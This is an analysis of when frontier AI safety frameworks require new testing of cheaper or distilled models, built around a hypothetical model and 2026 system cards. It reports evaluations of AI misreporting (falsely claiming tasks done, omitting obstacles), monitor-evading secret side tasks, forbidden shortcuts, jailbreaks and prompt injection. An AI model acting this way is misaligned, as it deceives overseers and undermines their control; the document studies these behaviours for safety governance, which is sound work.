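In an invented case, a company releases a flagship model called Heron, which took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and costs $10 a task to run. Full tests show that Heron is good enough at hacking to need strong safeguards but gives no serious help with biological weapons. A year later, the company has a stronger flagship and also wants to release Heron Lite, a smaller model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, partly on Heron's outputs. Heron Lite matches Heron on every benchmark the company has tried and costs $1 a task. How much more testing the company must do depends on whose rules it follows.

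### Effective compute as the trigger

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Some early rules used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. From October 2024, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The time limits helped catch improvements that take little compute.

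Under these rules, a company could have to run a new test without using more raw compute, because better algorithms also raise effective compute. Suppose the last model a company tested was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows three possible successors.

| Next model | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency of algorithms | Effective compute (FLOP) | Fourfold rule | Sixfold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
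| Same compute, better algorithms | 10²⁶ | 4 times | 4 × 10²⁶ | Test | No test |
| More compute, better algorithms | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 times | 8 × 10²⁶ | Test | Test |
| Less compute, better algorithms | 10²⁵ | 10 times | 10²⁶ | No test | No test |

The last row has the biggest efficiency gain but triggers no new tests. The company used the gain to train an equally good model with less compute, so effective compute stayed the same. Heron Lite doesn't trigger new tests either, because it performs like Heron and so has about the same effective compute, however little compute it took to train. The calculation doesn't include running costs.

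For leading companies, the effective compute multiples and the time limits would have required new tests at similar times. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. It then rises fourfold in about seven months and sixfold in about nine. A company that kept its training compute fixed and relied on better algorithms would take 15 months to reach the fourfold increase and 20 months to reach the sixfold one.

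### Why the multiples disappeared

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed at most three months between rounds of tests, and the company finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) says on the policy's web page that the extra days improved the tests because staff had more time to draw out the model's abilities. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

The 2023 policy also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic removed that number in 2024, saying the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough for precise predictions.

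Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current version, from July, no longer has the fourfold rule. It says it can't specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. It relies instead on detailed written arguments about risk.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives another reason to move away from training compute. Advances in reasoning had let OpenAI add capabilities with less training than before, so it was releasing better models more often. It responded with automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, plus occasional "deep dives" by human experts or outside evaluators to check the automated results.

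These are reasonable objections, but fixed numbers made it easier to tell when a company had broken its own policy. Anthropic could identify its three-day lapse because the policy gave a date. If a company instead promises to test models that it judges to be much stronger, outsiders can dispute the judgement but will struggle to show that it broke a rule. The compute multiples were less useful than the time limits, since outsiders would have needed the company's private figures to check them.

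### How much stronger must a model be?

Anthropic still reports on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and includes the results of capability and alignment evaluations for each. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

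Heron Lite would not trigger that separate analysis, because it is no better than Heron. It would appear in the next Risk Report, though Anthropic says it will probably analyse similar models together. Each report covers models deployed by a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could wait about seven months for the next report, roughly as long as an open-weight model took to match Claude Mythos at hacking.

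Anthropic's rule for a separate analysis lists chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research as dangers. It doesn't list hacking, which is Heron's most dangerous skill.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes that the increase could materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

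Google DeepMind checks models after post-training to find out whether their performance has risen. It looks at each model's size, its origin, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Even this initial check is optional for models that aren't at the frontier.

The tests Heron Lite needs therefore depend on how the company classifies it. A new frontier model would need a full assessment. A later version of Heron would need only the initial check, which Heron Lite would probably pass without further tests because its scores haven't risen. A model behind the frontier might get no check. Heron Lite could fit any of these descriptions, since it matches last year's frontier, derives from Heron and is weaker than the company's current best model.

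OpenAI's framework is similarly ambiguous. It covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release and gives o1 and o3 as examples. Those models led the field at the time, but cheap models now match them on some tests. Heron Lite is a frontier model if "frontier" means a fixed level of ability, because Heron was one, but not if it means the leading edge at the time of release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, settles unclear cases.

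Less information is available about the other large developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, found that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had rules on when or how often to evaluate models. It listed no such rule for xAI, whose policy relies more on benchmark scores than most. Amazon applies safeguards when tests show that a frontier model has crossed a critical threshold, and Microsoft sorts models into levels from low to critical. In the passages METR quotes, both companies define the threshold or levels by what a model can do, so a lower running cost wouldn't move Heron Lite into a higher category.

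Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If several other companies already offered models as good as Heron, Meta could argue that Heron Lite enables nothing unique. That argument makes sense when many models already have the same ability, but it is weaker if those models are too expensive for most attackers.

### Copies of a tested model

Of the three leading developers, only OpenAI has a framework that deals directly with compressed and distilled models. The framework covers distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". According to a footnote, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one below its "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has risen significantly.

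This makes sense for biology in Heron's case, because the original gave no serious help with weapons and a copy with the same general ability probably won't either. The company would still need some evidence that capability hadn't risen, because distillation can make a student stronger than the model it started from.

Hacking is a harder case, because Heron is above the threshold and the footnote doesn't cover copies of such models. OpenAI's general rule applies instead, which covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report deals with the risk. Such a report describes the protections around a model and the evidence that they work. OpenAI could therefore argue that Heron's report covers Heron Lite, and it expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next.

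That argument holds for protections outside the model, such as account bans and filters, as long as OpenAI applies them to the copy too, but not for refusals, which compression or distillation can weaken. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but without a test of the copy, that evidence might appear only after someone has misused the copy.

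Google DeepMind's rule for later versions has the same weakness, since both of its conditions concern a rise in capability. A 4-bit copy that performed slightly worse than the original but refused far fewer harmful requests would meet neither. Google DeepMind says it also learns from monitoring after release, so it could find the problem then, but the copy would already be in use.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are better on this point because they include alignment evaluations and safeguards for every model they cover. If the company weakened a safeguard described in an earlier report, it would have to track the change and report it if noteworthy. But the policy doesn't require any of this before the copy goes on sale.

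### Rules that take account of cost

Anthropic has one threshold, for automated research, that a model could cross just by becoming cheaper. One way to meet it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as "within a factor of 5".

Suppose a model could do all of that work but would cost 20 times as much as the staff. On a plain reading, it would not meet the threshold. If its running costs then fell by 90%, it would cost twice as much as the staff and would meet the threshold without any new capabilities.

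Anthropic would then classify the model as "highly capable". If it removed so much from a public Risk Report that readers couldn't judge the overall risk, it would have to give an outside reviewer a much fuller version. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls "highly capable" a very high bar, so this rule has little bearing on ordinary price cuts, but it shows that a company can include cost when defining which models are dangerous.

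Cheaper inference could also make Anthropic's rules apply sooner to models it uses internally. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Some of its danger thresholds depend on usage as well as capability, and one covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. If a tenfold price cut led Anthropic to replace a few supervised agents with thousands of unsupervised ones, the risk could rise even though each agent was no more capable.

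Cost plays a smaller role in OpenAI's framework. Among other conditions, OpenAI tracks a danger only if older tools couldn't cause the same harm, including "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An old kind of attack can therefore count as new if AI makes it cheaper. But OpenAI uses this condition to choose which dangers to track, and the condition doesn't require a new test each time the cost falls.

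OpenAI's threshold for hacking is more open to interpretation. A model can reach "High" by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". If a criminal cannot afford to attack 10,000 companies, a large price cut removes a bottleneck. But OpenAI's examples are about automating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, so it was probably thinking of skill and labour.

Another OpenAI rule covers significant changes in how it offers an existing model, if they make earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are letting users fine-tune the model, releasing the model's parameters and adding major features. OpenAI doesn't mention price, but a tenfold price cut could still qualify, for instance if use then grew tenfold and the Safeguards Report had assumed that human reviewers could keep up with the number of suspicious accounts.

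Companies might reply that their original tests already allow for cheaper use. OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of a model with its strongest settings and the best available tools. Google DeepMind tries to test with enough inference compute to reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model. If Heron's hacking score had stopped rising at a budget larger than any attacker is likely to have, a price cut would change little.

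Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out best-of-N, a basic technique in which a model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. Cheaper inference allows more attempts for the same money. OpenAI says it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do and reassesses its tests as methods improve, but it doesn't say that lower prices would prompt a reassessment.

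### The EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it will assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act. It requires them to define risk levels in terms of what a model can do. They may also include a model's tendencies and estimates of the risk itself, which allows them to consider cost.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it applies the code and California's law, and said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document covers only models that meet the legal definitions. The EU would presume that Heron Lite poses systemic risk because its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Heron Lite would be below California's threshold if the state counted only the model's own training.

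OpenAI runs mainly automated tests on every model within the framework's scope before releasing it, and adds expert testing or outside evaluations where it needs more evidence. Heron Lite would therefore get at least a short test. The framework would require no test if OpenAI had trained Heron Lite with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the EU did not count the compute behind Heron's outputs.

After releasing a model, OpenAI must carry out a systemic risk assessment and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. OpenAI's three examples of what could cause this are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and a material increase in risk from the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems".

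The last example is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a full assessment because a model has become cheaper. If Heron's price fell to a tenth and criminals began using it on a much larger scale, the risk would rise even though the model hadn't changed. But "use" could mean everything customers do with the model, or only its use within OpenAI's own products. The rule also applies only if risk rises, so a price cut that brought in mostly harmless new customers wouldn't trigger it.

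OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Heron Lite wouldn't be among them, because the company already has a stronger flagship. Even for those that are, OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code.

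Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. A large price cut could count as the second. But OpenAI says only that it may run these tests from time to time, so it is largely free to decide that a particular cut doesn't call for one.

### Is a cheaper copy "similarly safe"?

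A more compute-efficient copy of a model could reasonably count as "similarly safe or safer", but equal benchmark scores wouldn't be enough to show it. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the code for the conditions instead of setting them out. In ordinary language, the phrase means comparing how safe the models are, and two equally capable models can differ in how often they refuse harmful requests or take destructive actions.

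A company would have the strongest case for claiming the status for Heron itself running on a cheaper chip, and the next strongest for an 8-bit copy. To claim it honestly for a 4-bit copy or for Heron Lite, the company would have to run at least a short test, because either one might behave differently from Heron.

Wider use makes the comparison harder. If the lower price led people to run ten times as many tasks, Heron Lite could do more total harm than Heron even though each answer was just as safe. A regulator who would accept the claim after comparing only the models might not accept it after comparing their total effects.

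In OpenAI's account, the status is a reason to skip a six-monthly update. A developer must still reassess a model when there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are no longer acceptable. So even if a regulator agreed that Heron Lite was as safe as Heron, evidence of growing misuse could still require a full assessment.

### Which rules require a test?

The table applies each rule to Heron Lite and to a simpler case in which the company cuts the price of Heron itself by 90%. In each row, both models belong to the company whose rule is being applied.

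| Rule | Heron Lite | Heron at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | None, unless the six-month assessment is due | None, unless the six-month assessment is due |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | None, unless the three-month tests are due | None, unless the three-month tests are due |
| Anthropic, now | No separate analysis; evaluation results in the next Risk Report | No separate analysis; covered again in the next Risk Report |
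| Google DeepMind, now | Full if it is a new frontier model, a short check if it is a later version of Heron, optional if it is behind the frontier | None |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Automated tests if it is a frontier model; otherwise probably none | None, unless the price cut makes earlier reports inapplicable |
| OpenAI, under the EU code | Automated tests before release | Full if wider use materially increases risk; otherwise an optional short test |

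Full assessments are the exception, and the clearest requirement for one applies only if the company calls Heron Lite a new frontier model. A company that wanted to avoid the work could call it an update to Heron, and none of the three leading companies needs outside permission to do so. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's committee and to Anthropic's "significantly more capable" standard.

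None of the three explains how to treat a large price cut on an unchanged model. Anthropic comes closest because its reports cover every public model at least twice a year. But a report can satisfy the policy by repeating Heron's old test results, even if those tests used no more than a budget many attackers can now afford.

The companies also leave a gap for compressed or distilled copies of models already above a danger threshold. These copies most need safeguard tests, because a copy that stops refusing harmful requests would give users an ability the company has already judged dangerous. OpenAI could close much of the gap by adding a sentence to its footnote.

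### OpenAI's next framework

OpenAI has a chance to do so, because it announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the decision followed the breach and a finding that OpenAI's Astra model may have reached the critical threshold for hacking.

Some of OpenAI's newer rules depend on the stage a model has reached. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November) distinguishes between containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A company could train a model like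 Heron Lite on a stronger model's answers without reinforcement learning, so a rule about reinforcement learning runs might never apply to it.

The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August would be harder to avoid through efficiency gains. It checks every token a model produces and uses about 20% more compute. According to Constantin, OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models "at Sol capability and above". This threshold is fixed, so a model that reaches it needs monitoring during reinforcement learning whether it costs $10 or $1 a task, even if OpenAI has since built a more capable model. OpenAI could set the same kind of threshold for safety tests, and Heron Lite would then need testing if it was at least as capable as Sol.

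## What have companies tested when they released cheaper models?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tested their cheaper models more than a narrow reading of their frameworks required, and Google did about as much as its framework required. All three reran tests of how their models handle harmful requests. To assess the most dangerous abilities, Anthropic ran a shorter set of tests on its cheapest model, and Google relied on results from other models.

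### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the fourfold rule

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, was cheaper than the company's previous flagship, Claude 3 Opus, and much better at programming. In an internal test of fixing bugs in open-source programs or adding features to them, Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Opus solved 38%. Anthropic said that Sonnet still fell short of a fourfold rise in effective compute, the point at which the company's policy called for a full set of tests.

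That followed the rule, but it shows how much could go untested under the rule. Fixing software takes many of the same skills as breaking into it, so a 26-point jump was a good reason to test for hacking ability, regardless of the compute estimate.

Cheap models are also hard to place on a scale of effective compute. A developer who wants low running costs can make a model smaller and train it on more text, which might take three times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability. Suppose a company fully tests such a model, then trains a large model in the ordinary way with three times the small model's compute. The increase is threefold if the company counts compute spent, so the rule requires no new tests. But it is ninefold if the company counts performance, because the small model performs only as well as an ordinary model trained with a third of its compute. Outsiders didn't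 know which way of counting Anthropic used.

### Claude Haiku, a year apart

Anthropic's smallest models have become both cheaper and more dangerous. When Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, The Decoder reported that Anthropic considered the model's weapons risk especially low and released it with lighter restrictions than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1. Haiku 5.5 followed a year later and costs about 75% less to run on average, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). But Anthropic treats the new model as CB-1, meaning it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

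Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that, on four automated tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, the mid-range model from June, and lower than Opus 5. Anthropic skipped the tests that use human experts and participants because Haiku 5.5 is "not at the frontier". That was reasonable for CB-1 because the company had already decided to apply the corresponding safeguards.

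The omission matters more for CB-2, the higher level, which covers new weapons. Anthropic reasoned that its stronger models hadn't reached CB-2, so Haiku 5.5 hadn't either. That inference holds only if Haiku is weaker at the skills needed to make weapons. In one section of a test, models had to predict what properties different RNA sequences would have, and Haiku beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But it struggled to turn those predictions into new designs and to complete long research tasks, so Anthropic's conclusion is probably right. But a company that looked only at general benchmarks would have missed that Haiku was better at this kind of prediction.

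Haiku 5.5 is also better at hacking than Haiku 4.5. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Haiku 5.5 beat Sonnet 5 on ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits. But on a set of multi-stage attacks, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, while a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 managed only 3.3%.

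In another test, on known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, Haiku 5.5 ran code of its choosing in 4 of 410 runs, or about 1%. If every run had the same chance of success, an attacker would have a 62% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs, and could afford that many with Haiku. But the four successes may all have come from one or two easy flaws, in which case more runs against the other flaws would not help.

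Most of the safeguard results improved. Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. The company also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% to 7.1%. But Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse in long conversations about weapons when developers used it without a system prompt.

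Anthropic also gave Haiku 5.5 ordinary jobs with a secret, harmful side task, such as planting a back door in a computer system. On one test, when an automated monitor couldn't read its reasoning, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Part of the difference came from Haiku declining to try.

### Claude Sonnet 5.5

Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, is much closer to the flagship. It scored 167.93 on the company's capability index, less than 1% below the more expensive Opus 5.5, which scored 169.12. The two models differ more on dangerous tasks. Sonnet 5.5's completion rate on the multi-stage attacks was about 21 percentage points lower, and Anthropic estimates that it is much less capable than Opus 5.5 of developing new chemical or biological weapons.

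Anthropic used that estimate to choose Sonnet's safeguards. It gave Sonnet the biological protections it had built for Opus 5 and reserved the broader ones, which also block some legitimate research, for Opus 5.5. Here the tests helped users as well as the public, because if Anthropic had judged Sonnet by its index score, it would have restricted the model more than it thought necessary.

For the higher danger thresholds, Anthropic again relied on its results for the stronger model. It had found that Opus 5.5 did not reach them, so it concluded that Sonnet 5.5 didn't either. It also ran three automated tests related to CB-1, on which Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 and at least as high as Sonnet 5.

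The alignment results were mixed. Across about 4,100 simulated sessions, Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattering users or falsely claiming to have finished a task. But when pressured, it was more likely to say something it believed was false. It was also more successful at secret side tasks when the monitor couldn't read its reasoning.

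Sonnet 5 had shown a similar pattern in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says it "does not advance our capability frontier" but rates its alignment risk as very low, yet higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Evaluators would have missed this higher risk under a policy that exempted every model behind the frontier from alignment tests.

### GPT-6.2 Sol

GPT-6.2 Sol is the closest real counterpart to Heron Lite. It matches OpenAI's September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on general benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra a "frontier model" and Sol an efficient model for everyday work. OpenAI could have argued that Sol wasn't a frontier model and so fell outside its framework.

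OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both Astra and Sol and includes evaluations of hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusions that Sol met the Critical threshold for hacking and the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons but, unlike the new Astra, didn't reach High for self-improvement.

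The hacking result is the best evidence for testing cheaper models. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Eleven weeks later, a much cheaper model had reached the same level. OpenAI described the two GPT-6.2 models as its most capable yet for cybersecurity tasks. Taken literally, this means Sol is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra, although it only matched Astra's general benchmark score.

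OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak than before, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz says this partly solved the problem. OpenAI found that the models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which would matter to a company that uses thousands of cheap agents.

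OpenAI had already classified cheaper models as dangerous in July, when its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated Terra and Luna as High in both hacking and biology, the same as the flagship Sol. OpenAI called the family's safeguards its "most robust yet". But the biosecurity group SecureBio tested Sol before release and found that it refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90% (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio). OpenAI may have improved Sol between that test and the release.

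Smaller updates came with shorter documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from early October, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, both cover refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment. One of Terra's alignment tests gives the model a forbidden shortcut during hard hacking problems and checks whether the model uses it. A company that can run such tests for a minor update can also run them for most cheaper copies.

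### Google's Flash models

Google has relied on earlier results more openly than the other two. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* uses the dangerous-capability results for Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model that had reached none of the company's critical levels. This reasoning is sound if Flash is weaker than Pro at each dangerous task.

When Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, it relied on its evaluation of the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) explains that this evaluation found that 3.7 reached none of the danger levels in the company's framework. Google judged that 3.8 had no "material increases in performance" in the relevant areas, so it was also unlikely to reach those levels.

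This argument is weaker than the one for Gemini 3 Flash, because a stronger model's results put an upper limit on what a weaker model can do, while an older model's results don't limit what its successor can do. The argument depends on showing that the successor hasn't improved, and the card doesn't describe how Google did so. The card also advertises improvements in software engineering and agentic work, both of which are useful for hacking. Google could easily fix this by publishing both models' scores on a few hacking tasks.

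The argument also gets weaker each time a company reuses it. If each of four updates made a model 10% better at a dangerous task, each might be too small to count as a material increase, but together they would make it 46% better (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). Google tested 3.7 in full, so the conclusion about 3.8 is only one update away from a full evaluation.

Google did rerun its content-safety tests. The results in English were slightly better than for 3.7, but the rate of policy violations across other languages rose by 5.4 percentage points. Staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the overwhelming majority were false alarms or not egregious. The result resembles the larger losses in Korean and Arabic that researchers found in compressed models. Google needed little effort to discover it because the tests are automated.

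Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July, is the closest of these releases to a pure efficiency gain. Sankrityayan (2026), in *Gemini 3.6 Flash Is Here*, describes it as doing roughly the same thinking as Gemini 3.5 Flash with fewer tokens and tool calls, and for less money. But efficiency wasn't the only change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* mentions that the company had recently strengthened its protections against the most serious risks and was still working on resistance to jailbreaks. New protections are themselves a reason to test safeguards, to find out whether they work.

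### Tests by model

For DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, the table lists only tests by outsiders. AISI tested the model's hacking skills and refusals, and Anthropic compared its resistance to prompt injection with that of other models. These tests don't show what DeepSeek itself tested before release.

| Model | Claim about its status | Capability tests | Safeguard tests | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
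| GPT-6.2 Sol | Efficient model for everyday work | Hacking, biology and chemistry, AI self-improvement | Refusals, jailbreaks | Conduct as an agent, honesty about obstacles |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not more capable than the company's best | Hacking, automated biology and chemistry tests, AI research; higher thresholds judged from Opus 5.5 | Harmful coding and computer tasks | Misleading behaviour, secret side tasks |
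| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Not at the frontier | Hacking, automated biology and chemistry tests; no tests with human experts or participants | Harmful requests, prompt injection | Secret side tasks |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No material increase over Gemini 3.7 Flash | Judged from Gemini 3.7 Flash; no new results in the card | Automated content tests, human red teaming | None in the card |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (outside tests) | Not covered | Hacking (AISI) | Refusals (AISI), prompt injection (Anthropic's comparison) | Not covered |

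A gap in the table doesn't prove that a company skipped a test, because companies choose what to publish. Google may have run alignment tests on Gemini 3.8 Flash without mentioning them in the card. Sometimes a company has a good reason for leaving results out. Anthropic didn't report full results for Haiku 4.5 on three scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained that the model's responses often mentioned being tested, so it didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

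Comparing one release with the next is also difficult because the tests keep changing. When OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna to Astra's card in September, it had updated some of its alignment tests and had to include new scores for Astra. Google warns that its latest content test results are hard to compare with those in earlier cards because it has improved the tests. An outsider comparing published scores could mistake the effect of a new test for a change in the model.

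Many of the scores also come from models tested without the protections that users encounter. Anthropic switched off Haiku's cybersecurity safeguards to measure its hacking skills, and most of its prompt injection tests left out additional defences. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the scores overstate what an ordinary customer could do with it. For an open-weight model such as V4-Pro, there may be no outside protections to add.

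### When new tests found nothing new

Some rounds of testing changed very little. In August, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, again classified both as High in hacking and biology, and kept the same safeguards. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. If every release were like these, a full set of tests each time would be hard to justify.

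Dangerous capabilities can stay much the same while refusals change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry. But Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of harmful coding requests, compared with 88.5% for Mythos 5.1, the lowest rate among the models Anthropic compared being that of Opus 5.5. A company that repeated only the weapons tests would have missed the important difference.

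SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an even clearer example, although it concerns OpenAI's flagship and not the cheaper Sol. SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological capabilities. But when it switched off OpenAI's separate filters, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, which GPT-6 Astra had refused under the same conditions. OpenAI's full set of protections blocked these requests throughout, so the flaw would have exposed the public only if those filters failed.

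SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its preliminary findings four days later. By 6 November OpenAI had supplied updated versions for testing. After the fix, the model refused every request on that test even without the filters. The work was finished before the release on 17 November. For a cheaper model, a test this quick is much easier to justify than a full assessment, and this one found a fault that comparing the two models' biology scores would not have revealed.

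## What else could trigger a new evaluation?

Researchers and companies have suggested several triggers besides training compute: how well a model predicts text, its combined score on many benchmarks, what it costs to complete a dangerous task, and new techniques that make existing models stronger. A good trigger would respond to efficiency gains, apply before release, be hard to game, and require few resources to check.

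### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, to set "common limits" for AI companies. Companies would promise not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. After reaching the milestone, the companies would agree on the next limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage of the proposal.

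Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 50%. He doesn't know what those abilities will be, and he warns that companies may not be testing for them yet. He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them. Developers may have little time to do this, because loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months if it kept falling by 0.156 a year, the recent rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured.

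A loss threshold is better than a compute threshold at catching models that match a leading model with less compute. If a newcomer's pretraining reaches the leader's loss of 0.76 with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold may miss the newcomer's model, but a loss threshold of 0.76 covers both models. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Loss is also easy to measure and available before the later stages of training begin.

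But loss doesn't change when a model needs less compute to run. A trigger based on loss can also miss a distilled model like the hypothetical Heron Lite, which might predict text worse than Heron and still match it after further training.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

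| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but high loss doesn't show it is weak. So a developer could reasonably use low loss as a reason to test, but not high loss as a reason to skip testing.

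His second objection is that companies could game the limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his argument that a company could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model trained never to use the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss a subtler one unless they could read the training code and data. They might also need to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

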